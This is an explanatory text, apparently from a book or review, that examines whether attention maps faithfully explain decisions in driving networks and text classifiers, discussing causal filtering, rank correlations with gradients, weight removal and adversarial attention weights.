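Kim and Canny treated the raw maps as incomplete explanations. They argued that an attention network has to keep everything that might be relevant so that later layers can determine what is. Their example is foliage in a part of the image where road signs often appear. The network gives it weight, and the later layers determine that it is not a sign.

They therefore added a procedure called causal filtering, which works on the map after the network has produced it:

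1. The program enlarges the attention map to the size of the image, smooths it, and scatters 500 random points over it, with more points where the weight is larger.
2. A clustering algorithm groups points that lie close together in the image and in time, and discards isolated ones.
3. The program draws an outline around each group and sets all the pixels inside it to zero.
4. The network processes the altered image. If its prediction hardly suffers, the program removes that region from the map.

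By this test, most of the attended regions in the raw maps were spurious (62% in the Comma.ai recordings and 58% in the Berkeley recordings).

The exact percentages depend on the choice of test. A black patch is unlike anything in the training videos, so it may disturb the network for reasons unrelated to the object it covers. The program also masks only one region at a time. If the left and right lane markings each provide enough information to steer by, removing either one changes little, and the filter could discard both. Kim and Canny sometimes describe the test as measuring an effect on the output and sometimes as measuring a loss of accuracy. These can differ, since masking a shadow that had misled the network would change the output but make it more accurate.

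Calling the discarded regions "spurious" is also a little harsh. Covering a bush changes nothing because there is no stop sign there, but a sign in that spot might have changed the output. The region is much like a tripwire in an Atari game. Causal filtering is suited to finding what in the scene influenced the steering, and it tends to delete places the network was monitoring for things that did not appear. The filtered map may be preferable for a passenger who wants to know why the car turned, but an engineer checking whether the network would respond to a sign may need the raw one.

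### Whether unattended regions can affect the output

Causal filtering tests only the regions that receive a lot of attention. It can remove from an attention map the regions that didn't affect the output, but it can't identify influential regions that received little attention. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), however, wrote in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* that areas inside the attended region could have a causal effect on the output, while "those outside cannot".

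That claim is too strong for their own network, which used soft attention over a 12-by-20 grid of positions and predicted both acceleration and changes of course. Softmax gave every position some weight, so the attended region had no sharp edge. Someone has to choose the weight below which a position counts as unattended, and the positions below it still enter the sum. Each share may be tiny, but there can be more than 200 of them.

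The vectors also draw on large, overlapping areas of the image. In the five-layer image network of Kim and Canny, which the later study largely reused, neighbouring positions are only 8 pixels apart, but each vector draws on a window more than 50 pixels wide, almost a third of the width of a 160-pixel image. A pedestrian well outside the bright patch can therefore still contribute to the vector that received the weight.

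A change in an unattended region can also change the weights. If a child ran into a part of the image that had little weight, that position could take weight from the others, so a map made without the child doesn't show that the child would have made no difference. The controller also remembers earlier frames and receives data on the car's motion, so some information reaches the output without passing through the current frame's attention weights.

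An experiment in the same study suggests that the smaller weights were useful. Kim and colleagues trained versions of the network with a penalty for spreading the weights, which produced sparser maps. As they strengthened the penalty, the average error in acceleration rose from 2.29 to 2.33, 2.68 and finally 5.02 metres per second squared. They described the loss of accuracy as slight, which is fair for the two milder penalties but not for the last. The networks did better when they could draw on more of the image, so the areas outside the brightest patches probably contributed. The experiment is not conclusive, because the penalty affected training throughout. Cutting off the small weights in a trained network, as Mott and colleagues did, would be a more direct test.

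A weaker claim is reasonable. Dark positions contribute little to the current output through the sum, as long as the weights stay as they are and the vectors at those positions don't have unusually strong effects.

### Turning the maps into sentences

Kim and colleagues wanted to give passengers explanations in words, such as "because the light is red". They collected 6,984 dashcam videos, about 77 hours of driving, and asked people to imagine being driving instructors and write down what the driver was doing and why. They then trained a text generator to produce similar sentences from the video and the controller's output.

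To tie the sentences to the controller, they tried two ways of aligning the generator's attention with the controller's. In the strong version, the generator used the controller's weighted sums. In the weak version, it had its own attention weights, and training penalised differences from the controller's. They compared both with a generator whose attention was not aligned with the controller's.

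Human judges rated the explanations for 250 stretches of video. They accepted 66.0% from the weakly aligned generator, 64.0% from the one without alignment and 62.4% from the strongly aligned one, which had the closest connection to the controller. These differences amount to only four or five videos each. The researchers suggested that the strongly aligned version's attention included places where a stop sign could have been, which may have confused the text generator.

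The ratings measure what Jacovi and Goldberg would later call plausibility. The judges could see whether a sentence fitted the scene, but not whether the controller had used the red light. The training sentences didn't contain that information either, because they were onlookers' explanations of human drivers. Sharing a map may help keep a sentence focused on what the controller read, but it doesn't ensure that the sentence gives the real reason for the controller's action.

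### What researchers use in 2025 and 2026

These agents are now historical examples. Much current work on robots and some on driving uses vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models are usually transformers, so researchers can still extract attention maps from them. But they have many layers and heads, with residual connections around each attention step, instead of the single bottleneck that made the Atari agent fairly easy to examine. A map from one head therefore supports a much narrower claim about what influenced a movement.

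Another approach explains driving through named concepts instead of image regions. Researchers from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional published one such system, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), in *Nature* in September 2026. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, they inserted a module into the middle of an existing neural network that plans the car's path. The module classifies the situation using concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and the last part of the planner must use those concepts to decide what to do. The researchers trained it on 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes.

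*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a test car that repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone on a private track. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display indicated that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. An attention map is less specific than a named concept such as "stopped vehicle". It might well have shown a bright patch on the road ahead, and a viewer who saw the cone there could easily have concluded that the cone was the cause.

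In another test, the car stopped reliably for a cyclist because a separate emergency system applied the brakes. The safety driver had assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist, but the concepts showed that it had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. MIT News reports that the explanations helped safety drivers predict the car's behaviour, and that a larger online study with non-experts had similar results. The difference in driving performance was below 1%, according to Tomov.

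Tomov, a Motional engineer who co-led the research, calls the explanations causally faithful because the planner acts only on the concepts. He writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. In the cyclist test, however, the brakes came on without the planner's involvement, so his claim holds for the planner but not for the whole car.

Even within a planner, sending every decision through a set of concepts does not establish which concept caused a particular decision, and attention weights have the same problem. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, a study that shares a senior researcher with CW-Net, that the link between concepts and outputs in concept-based systems is typically only a correlation. For example, a driving system might activate the concept "passenger pickup" while it slows down, although the concept has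 no effect on its speed.

Rountree and colleagues therefore include each concept's effect in the training. If a concept is absent, replacing its vector with one that represents its presence should not change the output. The separate effects of the concepts that are present should add up to the expert's action, and the effects of all the concepts should add up to the total. They applied the method to simulated formation flying, a driving game and the classification of bird photographs.

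Their network combines the concept vectors with an attention layer. A concept whose vector is zero has a value of zero, so it adds nothing to the weighted sum however large its weight. But softmax still gives it a share of the weight, which leaves less for the other concepts. The training objective addresses this by penalising non-additive effects rather than by treating the weights as a measure of importance.

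Rountree and colleagues state that they measure the concepts' effects on the output and do not examine how the input produced the concepts. In the cone test, the display correctly showed that the planner stopped because of the "stopped vehicle" concept, but there was no stopped vehicle on the track. Finding out which part of the scene had activated the concept would require a further test on the input.

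## Do the weights predict which inputs matter?

Kim and Canny's causal filtering could not identify influential parts of the road scene that had small weights. A text, however, has few enough parts that researchers can test each one. In 2019, two groups compared the attention weights in text models with the effects of individual words and sentences on the output.

### Two other measures of importance

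Jain and Wallace trained recurrent networks with a single attention step on twelve data sets. In seven of these, the network sorted texts into two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, or posts about hockey and baseball. In four it answered questions about a passage, and in one it judged whether one sentence follows from another. For comparison, they trained networks with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, so a word's vector contains no information from its neighbours.

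They then computed two importance scores for every word of every test text. Gradient-based importance is how strongly the output responds to a slight change in the word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. For leave-one-out importance, they deleted the word, ran the network again and measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new output probabilities. With two classes, this is the size of the change in either class's probability. Both scores ignore direction, so a word that counts against the decision can score as highly as one that supports it.

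Jain and Wallace compared these scores with the attention weights using Kendall's tau, which measures how similar two rankings are. Tau is the number of word pairs in a text that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. If two rankings of three words differ only in the order of the last two, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so tau is 1/3.

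The table shows the average tau for each data set. A range covers the different classes or, for bAbI, three separate tasks.

| Texts | Average length in tokens | Gradients, recurrent encoder | Gradients, words encoded separately | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 179 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
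| Tweets about drug reactions | 20 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29–0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| AG News (world or business) | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Hospital notes, type of anemia | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
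| bAbI (questions about short stories) | 8–421 | 0.17–0.30 | 0.66–0.84 | 0.11–0.31 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow?) | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

A tau of 0.37, as on IMDB, means the attention weights and the gradients rank about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Encoding the words separately raises this to about 83%. On 20 Newsgroups, the recurrent network's weights agree with the gradients on only 54% of pairs for one class and 57% for the other.

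The large gap between the two encoders suggests that much of the disagreement arises before the attention step, when the recurrent encoder mixes information from different words. Jain and Wallace suspected this too. The simpler networks were about as accurate on classification, so their higher agreement there didn't come with much worse predictions, but they were markedly worse at answering questions.

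*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) says these experiments found "no consistent correlation", and Jain and Wallace's own abstract describes the weights as "frequently uncorrelated" with gradients. Both descriptions are a little too strong, since every average in the table is positive. On IMDB the correlation was statistically significant in at least 98% of reviews, although even a weak correlation can easily be significant in a long text. "Weakly correlated" describes most of the results better, with 20 Newsgroups as the main exception.

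Jain and Wallace also reported better agreement where a few words clearly indicate a class, as in the notes of patients with diabetes. Their averages give this little support, since tau between the weights and gradients was 0.38 for the notes labelled with diabetes and 0.47 for the others.

### How much a low tau proves

Tau counts every pair of words equally, including pairs in which neither word matters, so it can be low even when a heat map of the attention weights highlights the right words. Suppose that only five of the 115 words in a newsgroup post are important, and that the weights rank these five first in the right order but order the other 110 at random. Only 560 of the 6,555 pairs include an important word, so tau would average about 0.09, which is close to the actual result on 20 Newsgroups.

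Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words might lower tau in this way and offered a control. If irrelevant words were the whole problem, they should lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out importance just as much. But these two measures agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either of them. On average, the tau between them was more than 0.2 higher than the tau between attention and leave-one-out importance, and about 0.25 higher than the tau between attention and gradients. SNLI was the only exception. The networks that encoded words separately also received irrelevant words, but their weights still agreed fairly well with both measures.

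The control is good evidence that attention differs from the other two measures, but it doesn't show where in the ranking it differs. Gradients and leave-one-out importance both measure how the output responds to changing a word, so they could agree even about words with tiny effects, while attention agrees with them only about the few words that matter most. Jain and Wallace left this possibility open. They considered comparing only the top words, but saw no obvious way to choose how many to include or to correlate two lists containing different words.

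*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) makes a related criticism of tau, that tiny differences between importance scores can change the ranking. The paper recommends Pearson's r, a correlation that uses the sizes of the scores, and reports consistently higher agreement between explanation methods with it. However, one or two very large scores can dominate Pearson's r.

The choice of measure also matters in *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021), which compared attention weights in an image network with gradient-based importance on 10,000 test images. For most images, tau was only about 0.05, while the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, was above 0.7. That cosine similarity is weak evidence of agreement, because two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 typically score about 0.75.

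Another objection is that neither measure of input importance is known to be right. *Order in the Court* (2021) calls Jain and Wallace's approach "agreement as evaluation", and *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) argues against using it at all. In the transformer examined in the 2022 paper, established methods for scoring words did not correlate with one another, so it would be unreasonable to reject attention for failing to correlate with them. This objection is weaker against the 2019 results because the two measures largely agreed in the recurrent networks, though both could still be incomplete. Jain and Wallace said they did not regard either as ground truth, and that how high the correlation should be is subjective.

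Wiegreffe and Pinter, who replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found this half of the study convincing and criticized the other half, in which Jain and Wallace shuffled or replaced the weights. However, one of Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments affects how to interpret the correlations. When they trained the same networks with equal weights on all words, F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. They concluded that attention is a poor test case when a network barely needs it. The lowest correlations in the classification results come from a data set on which attention hardly helped, so the IMDB result is more informative, although even there equal weights lowered F1 only from 0.902 to 0.879.

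### Removing weights inside the attention layer

Serrano and Smith changed the weights themselves. They trained networks to sort questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and to predict the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Some networks had a single attention step over all the words, while others kept the hierarchical design of Yang and colleagues. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention step in each network, so in the hierarchical networks they tested the weights on sentences.

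In each test they set one or more weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and ran the output layer again. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero and give the output layer a kind of input it had never received in training. They did not run the encoder again, so the encoded inputs stayed the same.

This test is easier for attention to pass than Jain and Wallace's, because it checks only how the weights rank the encoded inputs. A failure could not be due to the encoder moving information from one word's vector to another's, but attention could pass and still give a wrong map of the original words.

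"Is Attention Interpretable?" (Serrano and Smith, 2019) first removes the item with the largest weight and, separately, a random other item. It then compares how much each removal changes the output probabilities, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Removing the top item had the larger effect in the vast majority of documents, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were similar. But the difference in effect was often close to zero, even when the top weight was larger by 0.4.

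Most removals did not change the decision. In the hierarchical networks with recurrent encoders, neither removal changed it for 89.6% of documents from Yahoo, 87.7% from Yelp, 87.1% from Amazon and 84.2% from IMDB. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because the documents are short, averaging from 4 sentences on Amazon to 16 on IMDB. When only one removal changed the decision, it was usually that of the top sentence.

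### Redundant evidence

Removing an important sentence may not change the decision because other sentences contain the same evidence. Serrano and Smith pointed out that a question about sports may mention sports in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

Attention weights can be a misleading guide to which inputs matter. For example, suppose a system classifies a five-sentence review by multiplying each sentence's score by its attention weight and adding the results. Three sentences score +1, towards "positive", and have weights of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. The other two score −1, towards "negative", and have weights of 0.06 and 0.04. The output is 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.80, and any result above zero means "positive".

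| Sentence | Weight | Push | Output without the sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | +1 | 0.667 | −0.133 |
| B | 0.30 | +1 | 0.714 | −0.086 |
| C | 0.20 | +1 | 0.750 | −0.050 |
| D | 0.06 | −1 | 0.915 | +0.115 |
| E | 0.04 | −1 | 0.875 | +0.075 |

The weights in this example are as informative as they can be. Every sentence would push the output equally hard before weighting, so its weight is exactly the size of its contribution. But removing any single sentence leaves the decision positive. The decision changes only when A, B and C, which together hold 90% of the weight, are all removed. A researcher who removed only the sentence with the highest weight could easily conclude that its weight had no bearing on the decision.

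Leave-one-out importance also ranks the sentences differently from the weights. From the largest change to the smallest, regardless of sign, the order is A, D, B, E, C. This agrees with the weights on seven of the ten pairs and disagrees on three, so tau is 0.4, in the same range as many of Jain and Wallace's results. Removing C does little because A and B support the same conclusion, while removing D leaves only E on the other side. Leave-one-out importance measures how much the output changes when a sentence is removed, while the weight is the sentence's share of the current sum. The two can differ when evidence is redundant, so a low correlation does not show that either is wrong.

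This defence of attention explains why removing a single input so often fails to change the decision, and it makes leave-one-out importance a questionable standard. But it doesn't explain why the weights disagree with gradients, which involve no removal. In the example, the gradient of the output with respect to a push is the weight itself, so the two would agree perfectly. It is also unknown how much of the low correlation in the real data comes from redundancy. The networks that encoded words separately had the same redundant texts, yet the correlation between their weights and leave-one-out importance was much higher, by about 0.375 on average.

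### Removing items until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith dealt with redundancy by removing several items in a row. They started at the top of a ranking and continued until the decision changed. A good ranking should get there with few removals, because the items responsible for the decision come first. Finding the smallest possible set would mean trying every combination, which is impractical for a long document, so they compared attention with three other rankings:

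- a random order
- an order by gradient, meaning how much the network's confidence in its decision would rise if the item's attention weight rose slightly
- an order by the product of this gradient and the weight

Redundancy affects all four rankings, so this comparison is a fairer test of attention than single removals are. The attention ranking usually needed fewer removals to change the decision than the random ranking, but often many more than either gradient-based ranking. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking found a smaller set of removals that changed the decision than attention did for more than half of the test documents. In each of the 16, it found the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as attention did.

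Ranking items by gradient separates those that support the decision from those that oppose it, which ranking by attention weight cannot do. With a linear output layer, the gradient for an item depends on how much its encoded input favours the predicted class over the others. Items that oppose the decision have negative gradients, so they go to the bottom of the list. The attention ranking can put such an item first, even though removing it makes the network more confident in its decision.

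*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a review that praises a great movie and adds that it is "too bad" it isn't available on home video. "Great", "too" and "bad" got the highest weights. This is reasonable if the weights are meant to show which words express sentiment, but overturning a positive verdict would require removing "great" and keeping "bad". Serrano and Smith recognised that their definition of importance is strict, since the most heavily weighted items might instead be those that push most strongly towards any class.

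Their additional tests show that the gradient alone is not a good guide either. They removed only the top item in each ranking and counted how often the decision changed. In 14 of 24 models, removing the top item in the gradient ranking changed the decision less often than removing the top item in the attention ranking. This makes sense, because an item's contribution is its weight times its effect per unit of weight, and the gradient measures only the second factor. Removing the top item in the product ranking, which uses both factors, changed the decision more often than removing the top item in the attention ranking in all 24 models.

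The number of words that could be removed before the decision changed also depended on the encoder. In networks with a recurrent encoder and attention over all the words, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the words, far more than the few with high weights. Decisions changed sooner when the encoder combined each word only with its two neighbours on either side, and sooner still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention generally ranked the items about as well as the gradients did, or better. Serrano and Smith suggested that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few words over many vectors, which would create redundancy even in a text where only one word matters.

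### Information in the encoded inputs

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about the attention layer. They used most of Jain and Wallace's data sets but changed the measure to mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They asked whether the encoded inputs with the largest weights also have the most mutual information with the output.

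Mutual information describes a pattern across many cases, so Wen and colleagues could not calculate it from a single document. They collected the vector with the highest weight from every test document, then the vector with the second-highest weight, and so on. They grouped similar vectors into clusters. For each rank, they estimated how much information a vector's cluster gives about the output. They then computed a version of Kendall's tau that counts mistakes near the top of the ranking more heavily.

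On this measure, additive attention averaged 0.80 across the data sets and encoders, attention with scores from a deeper network averaged 0.74, and scaled dot-product attention averaged 0.45. Additive attention on a recurrent encoder reached 0.92. Jain and Wallace had found little difference between additive and dot-product scores, so the choice of formula seems to matter more on this measure than on theirs.

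Wen and colleagues also checked whether attention had learned this ranking. When they fixed the attention weights and trained the rest of the network from scratch, the correlation fell on every data set, by between 0.07 on SNLI and 1.70 on the first bAbI task. When they kept the encoded inputs of a trained network and trained only a new attention layer, the correlation stayed the same or rose slightly. This is good evidence that additive attention learns to find informative vectors, rather than the encoder learning to move information to wherever the weights happen to be large.

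A correlation of 0.92 is compatible with the 0.37 on IMDB because the two measure different things. Jain and Wallace compared weights with the effects of original words, one document at a time. Wen and colleagues compared them with the information in encoded inputs, averaged by rank over a whole test set. A heat map is supposed to explain an individual decision, but the most heavily weighted vectors can be the most informative on average even if the ranking is wrong in many individual documents.

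Mutual information also doesn't show that the network used the information. If an encoder copies the word "terrible" into the vectors of its neighbours, all these vectors reveal something about the output, even those with so little weight that they contributed almost nothing to it. Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking became unreliable when the weights were close together, so the order of several moderately bright words on an attention map may mean little. They acknowledge that their results link the output only to the last hidden layer, and that a full explanation would have to link it to the original input.

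### Classifiers with a fixed query

Serrano and Smith's classifiers used a fixed query. Jain and Wallace's seem to have used one too, although their general formula allows the query to vary. Vashishth and colleagues, who adopted Jain and Wallace's classification design, write it with a learned constant vector as the only query. Wen and colleagues, who reused much of the original code, also say that the classification tasks have no query vector. In seven of Jain and Wallace's twelve data sets, therefore, the attention weights could vary only with the encoded inputs.

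Vashishth and colleagues argue that such a layer is a gate rather than attention, and that its weights therefore do not reflect the network's reasoning. The argument is not convincing as it stands, because a gate controls how much of each vector passes through and so still determines how much each vector contributes, whatever the layer is called. Their experiments are more useful, because they applied the same tests to tasks with and without a changing query.

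"Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks" (Vashishth et al., 2019) repeated Serrano and Smith's comparison between removing the item with the highest attention weight and removing a random one. In classifiers, the difference in effect was small even when the difference in weight was large. The difference in effect was substantial in question answering, natural language inference and translation. Shuffling the weights also did far more damage in those tasks than in classification. The paper concluded that attention weights are interpretable and correlate with importance when the query comes from a second text or from a decoder's state.

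Jain and Wallace's correlations do not show the same advantage. Their tau values for question answering, where the query did depend on the question, were among the lowest in the study, at 0.20 for CNN and between 0.17 and 0.30 for bAbI. Both findings could be right. When the answer depends on a few words in a passage of several hundred, attention may pick out those words correctly but rank the rest almost at random. Removing the top word would then have a large effect, but tau would stay low. Jain and Wallace's networks were also less accurate, answering 48% and 62% of the questions correctly on the two harder bAbI tasks, while those of Vashishth and colleagues scored above 92% on all three.

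A query computed from a question still differs from one computed from a running state, because the network computes it only once and the weighted sum does not feed into a later query. Jain and Wallace left translation to future work, partly because they thought explanations mattered more in classification, and Serrano and Smith tested only classifiers. Of the experiments described here, only Vashishth and colleagues' translation tests involved a state that changes from step to step. Those tests showed that the largest weight matters more than a random one, but they did not establish whether the weights as a whole rank the inputs correctly.

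Such a test would have to separate immediate effects from delayed ones. If a source word has a large weight while the decoder writes the third word, removing the source word at that step could leave the third word unchanged but alter the decoder's state, and so change the fifth. Its leave-one-out importance could then be high for the whole translation even though it was low for the third word. A researcher could keep the earlier steps fixed, remove one encoded input at a single step, and record the change in that step's output and every later one. Counting changed decisions would not be enough because, as Serrano and Smith warned, almost any disturbance can change the chosen word in a task with many possible outputs.

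## Can different weights give the same decision?

Besides the weak correlations, Jain and Wallace had a second argument against attention as an explanation. They argued that if a network would give the same output with very different attention weights, the weights it used cannot be the reason for that output. To see how often this happens, they replaced only the attention weights in each trained network, keeping the encoded inputs and the output layer fixed.

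### Shuffled and adversarial weights

In "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled the attention weights among the words of each test text 100 times, rerunning the output layer each time. They measured the change in output as total variation distance and took the median for each text. In many texts the median was small even though one word had originally had most of the weight.

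Jain and Wallace also used a program to search for alternative weights, which they called adversarial weights. For each text, the program adjusted several sets of weights to be as different as possible from the original weights and from one another while changing the output by at most 0.01. They raised this limit to 0.05 for question answering, because there are more possible answers and small changes to each add up. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by their Jensen-Shannon divergence, which reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when no word has weight in both sets. For many texts, the divergence came close to this maximum. Texts with most of their weight on one word were only slightly harder to manipulate.

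Jain and Wallace's main example is a film review whose writer thought about leaving after 15 minutes and called the film a waste of time. The network gave the review a probability of 0.01 of being positive. The original weights highlighted "waste", which looks like a sensible explanation. The adversarial weights highlighted "was", and the output was still 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the decision, so pointing to the highlighted word is a misleading way to explain it.

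Hospital notes that the network classified as showing diabetes were an exception. Shuffling their weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only weights fairly similar to the original ones. For notes classified as not showing diabetes, the search found very different weights. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words indicate diabetes so reliably that the prediction changes sharply when those words lose their weight. They also report that attention did better on both tests in networks that encode each word separately.

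### Why such weights exist

Suppose three positions push the decision by 2, 2 and −1. Two very different sets of weights give the same output:

0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7

0.1 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7

The divergence between these two sets of weights is 0.31. An attention map would highlight the first position in one case and the second in the other, but the output depends only on the weight of the third position. Because the weights sum to one, the output is always 2 − 3α₃, however the remaining weight is divided between the first two positions.

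Longer texts allow many more alternatives. A two-class classifier combines the weights into one score, so a text of 179 words, the average on IMDB, leaves 177 independent ways to change the weights without changing the score. Some of these changes move all the weight onto two words. This is possible whenever one word alone would give a higher score than the current one and the other would give a lower score. A long review probably contains many such pairs among the words that originally had almost no weight.

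Confident decisions leave even more room for the weights to differ. The output layer converts the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−s)), which hardly changes once the score is far from zero. At a probability of 0.5, a limit of 0.01 on the change in probability allows the score to move by only about 0.04 in either direction. The film review's probability of 0.01 corresponds to a score of about −4.6. To stay within the same limit, the adversarial weights for that review only had to keep the score below about −3.9.

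Putting the weight on "was" could give the same decision because the recurrent encoder may have mixed information about "waste" into the vector for "was". Moving the weight between the two words would then change the attention map much more than the information that reaches the output layer. Jain and Wallace did not test this explanation for the review.

The diabetes exception fits the same arithmetic. Suppose one word in a note pushes the decision by 4 and every other word by −1. If that word has a weight of 0.8, the score is 4 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 3, and no other weight on it gives the same score. Only the remaining 0.2 can be redistributed among the other words, so the divergence cannot exceed 0.14. In a note where every word pushes by −1, any weights give a score of −1. So the same network can have nearly unique weights for one document and interchangeable weights for another, depending on how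 many positions contain similar evidence.

A small median change across shuffles shows that a typical shuffle makes little difference, but a large minority may still change the output substantially. In the three-position example, a third of the shuffles of the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 put the 0.8 on the third position, which lowers the output to −0.4 and reverses the decision. The other shuffles leave the output unchanged, so the median change is zero.

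### Does another explanation make the first one false?

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that one cannot swap the weights freely, because the parts of the network that compute them are trained together with the encoder and the output layer. Jain and Wallace had bypassed those parts and set each weight freely. They had also run a separate search for every text, so they had not produced a network that would assign the adversarial weights itself.

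The objection is right if the query is fixed, because the map that highlights "was" then describes a calculation that this network would never perform on that review. Jain and Wallace conceded that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights. The objection is weaker for a system whose query comes from a running state, since a different state can produce very different weights for the same input.

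Replacing the weights is still a legitimate way to find out how the output layer responds to them. Serrano and Smith did something similar when they set weights to zero, and engineers routinely test a component by giving it inputs it would not normally receive. If most arrangements of the weights lead to the same decision, that decision did not depend on the particular arrangement in the attention map, even if the network could not have produced the others.

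Wiegreffe and Pinter also denied that a second explanation makes the first one false. In their view, people use attention weights as one possible explanation of a decision, not the only one. Other weights could have led to the same decision, but the network still reached it using the weights it had. They added that the weights can be changed most freely without changing the output in tasks with two classes, where the network combines many weights into one number. Shuffling the weights without changing the output was much harder on the CNN questions, which have many possible answers.

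Some of the alternative weights may even be good explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter noticed that the adversarial weights in the question-answering examples highlighted a different word of the correct type. In one example, John and Sandra both travel to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. The word "garden" appears twice in the story, and a network can produce the right answer from either occurrence. Jain and Wallace had already suggested that several explanations could be valid, but they maintained that a model should then highlight all of them.

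Jacovi and Goldberg trace part of the disagreement to researchers' often unstated assumption that similar decisions should have similar explanations and different decisions should have different ones. This is reasonable in many cases, but not all. A network may give two negative reviews the same score, one because it complains about the acting and the other because it complains about the plot, so their explanations should differ.

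Much of the dispute is about whether "the reason" for a decision is what supplied most of the sum or what affects the decision. In the three-position example, the first position supplied most of the sum, but only the weight on the third position determines the output. Many readers of a heat map probably assume that it shows both.

### Testing the weights as part of a whole network

Wiegreffe and Pinter thought researchers could still test attention fairly by training complete networks. In the conference talk on *Attention is not not Explanation*, they set out three conditions for treating the weights as a faithful explanation. The network should need attention to perform well, it should be hard to train a network that makes similar predictions with different weights, and the weights should be useful to a model that ignores context. They designed four tests, all on Jain and Wallace's classification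 tasks.

In one test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained systems with equal weights on all words. This hardly lowered F1 on the two sets of news texts, so they left those texts out of their later tests. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on the anemia notes.

This test shows whether a network can do well without attention, but a network trained with attention may still rely on it. Vashishth and colleagues found that on IMDB, a network trained with equal weights was 0.8 percentage points less accurate than one with learned weights. When they trained a network with attention and made its weights equal only afterwards, accuracy fell by 6.3 points, so that network did rely on its weights. On AG News, making the weights equal after training lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, so excluding those texts was reasonable.

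In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much attention weights vary by chance. They trained eight networks of the same design from different random starting parameters and compared their attention weights with those of the original network. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST, the sentences from film reviews. They varied widely on notes on patients without diabetes, so it is less impressive that Jain and Wallace found very different weights for those notes.

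That point about the adversarial search is fair, but it doesn't support using attention as an explanation. By the condition in their own talk, similar predictions with different weights are a reason to doubt the weights as an explanation, whether the difference comes from an adversary or a random number. Each map may still describe its own network correctly, as with Kim and Canny's steering networks, but a doctor can't use it to learn which words in the note are important for ruling out diabetes.

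### A network trained to have different weights

For the next test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary, which is a complete second network that imitates the outputs of the original while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. The training program minimised this quantity, added up over the texts:

difference between the outputs − λ × difference between the weights

The training objective measures the difference between outputs by total variation distance and the difference between weights by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is related to the Jensen-Shannon divergence but has no upper limit. The number λ, set before training, determines how much similarity between outputs to give up for different weights. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this training produces one set of parameters that has to work for every text.

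The table compares F1 for the original network, the network with equal weights, and two adversaries. The milder adversary is the most accurate one whose average divergence from the original weights was at least 0.4. The other has the highest average divergence, and the table gives a range where two settings of λ tied for the highest.

| Texts | Original weights | Equal weights | Milder adversary | Most divergent adversary |
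|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 at divergence 0.405 | 0.885–0.888 at 0.691 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 at 0.514 | 0.811 at 0.653 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 at 0.481 | 0.872 at 0.693 |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 at 0.409 | 0.643–0.645 at 0.693 |

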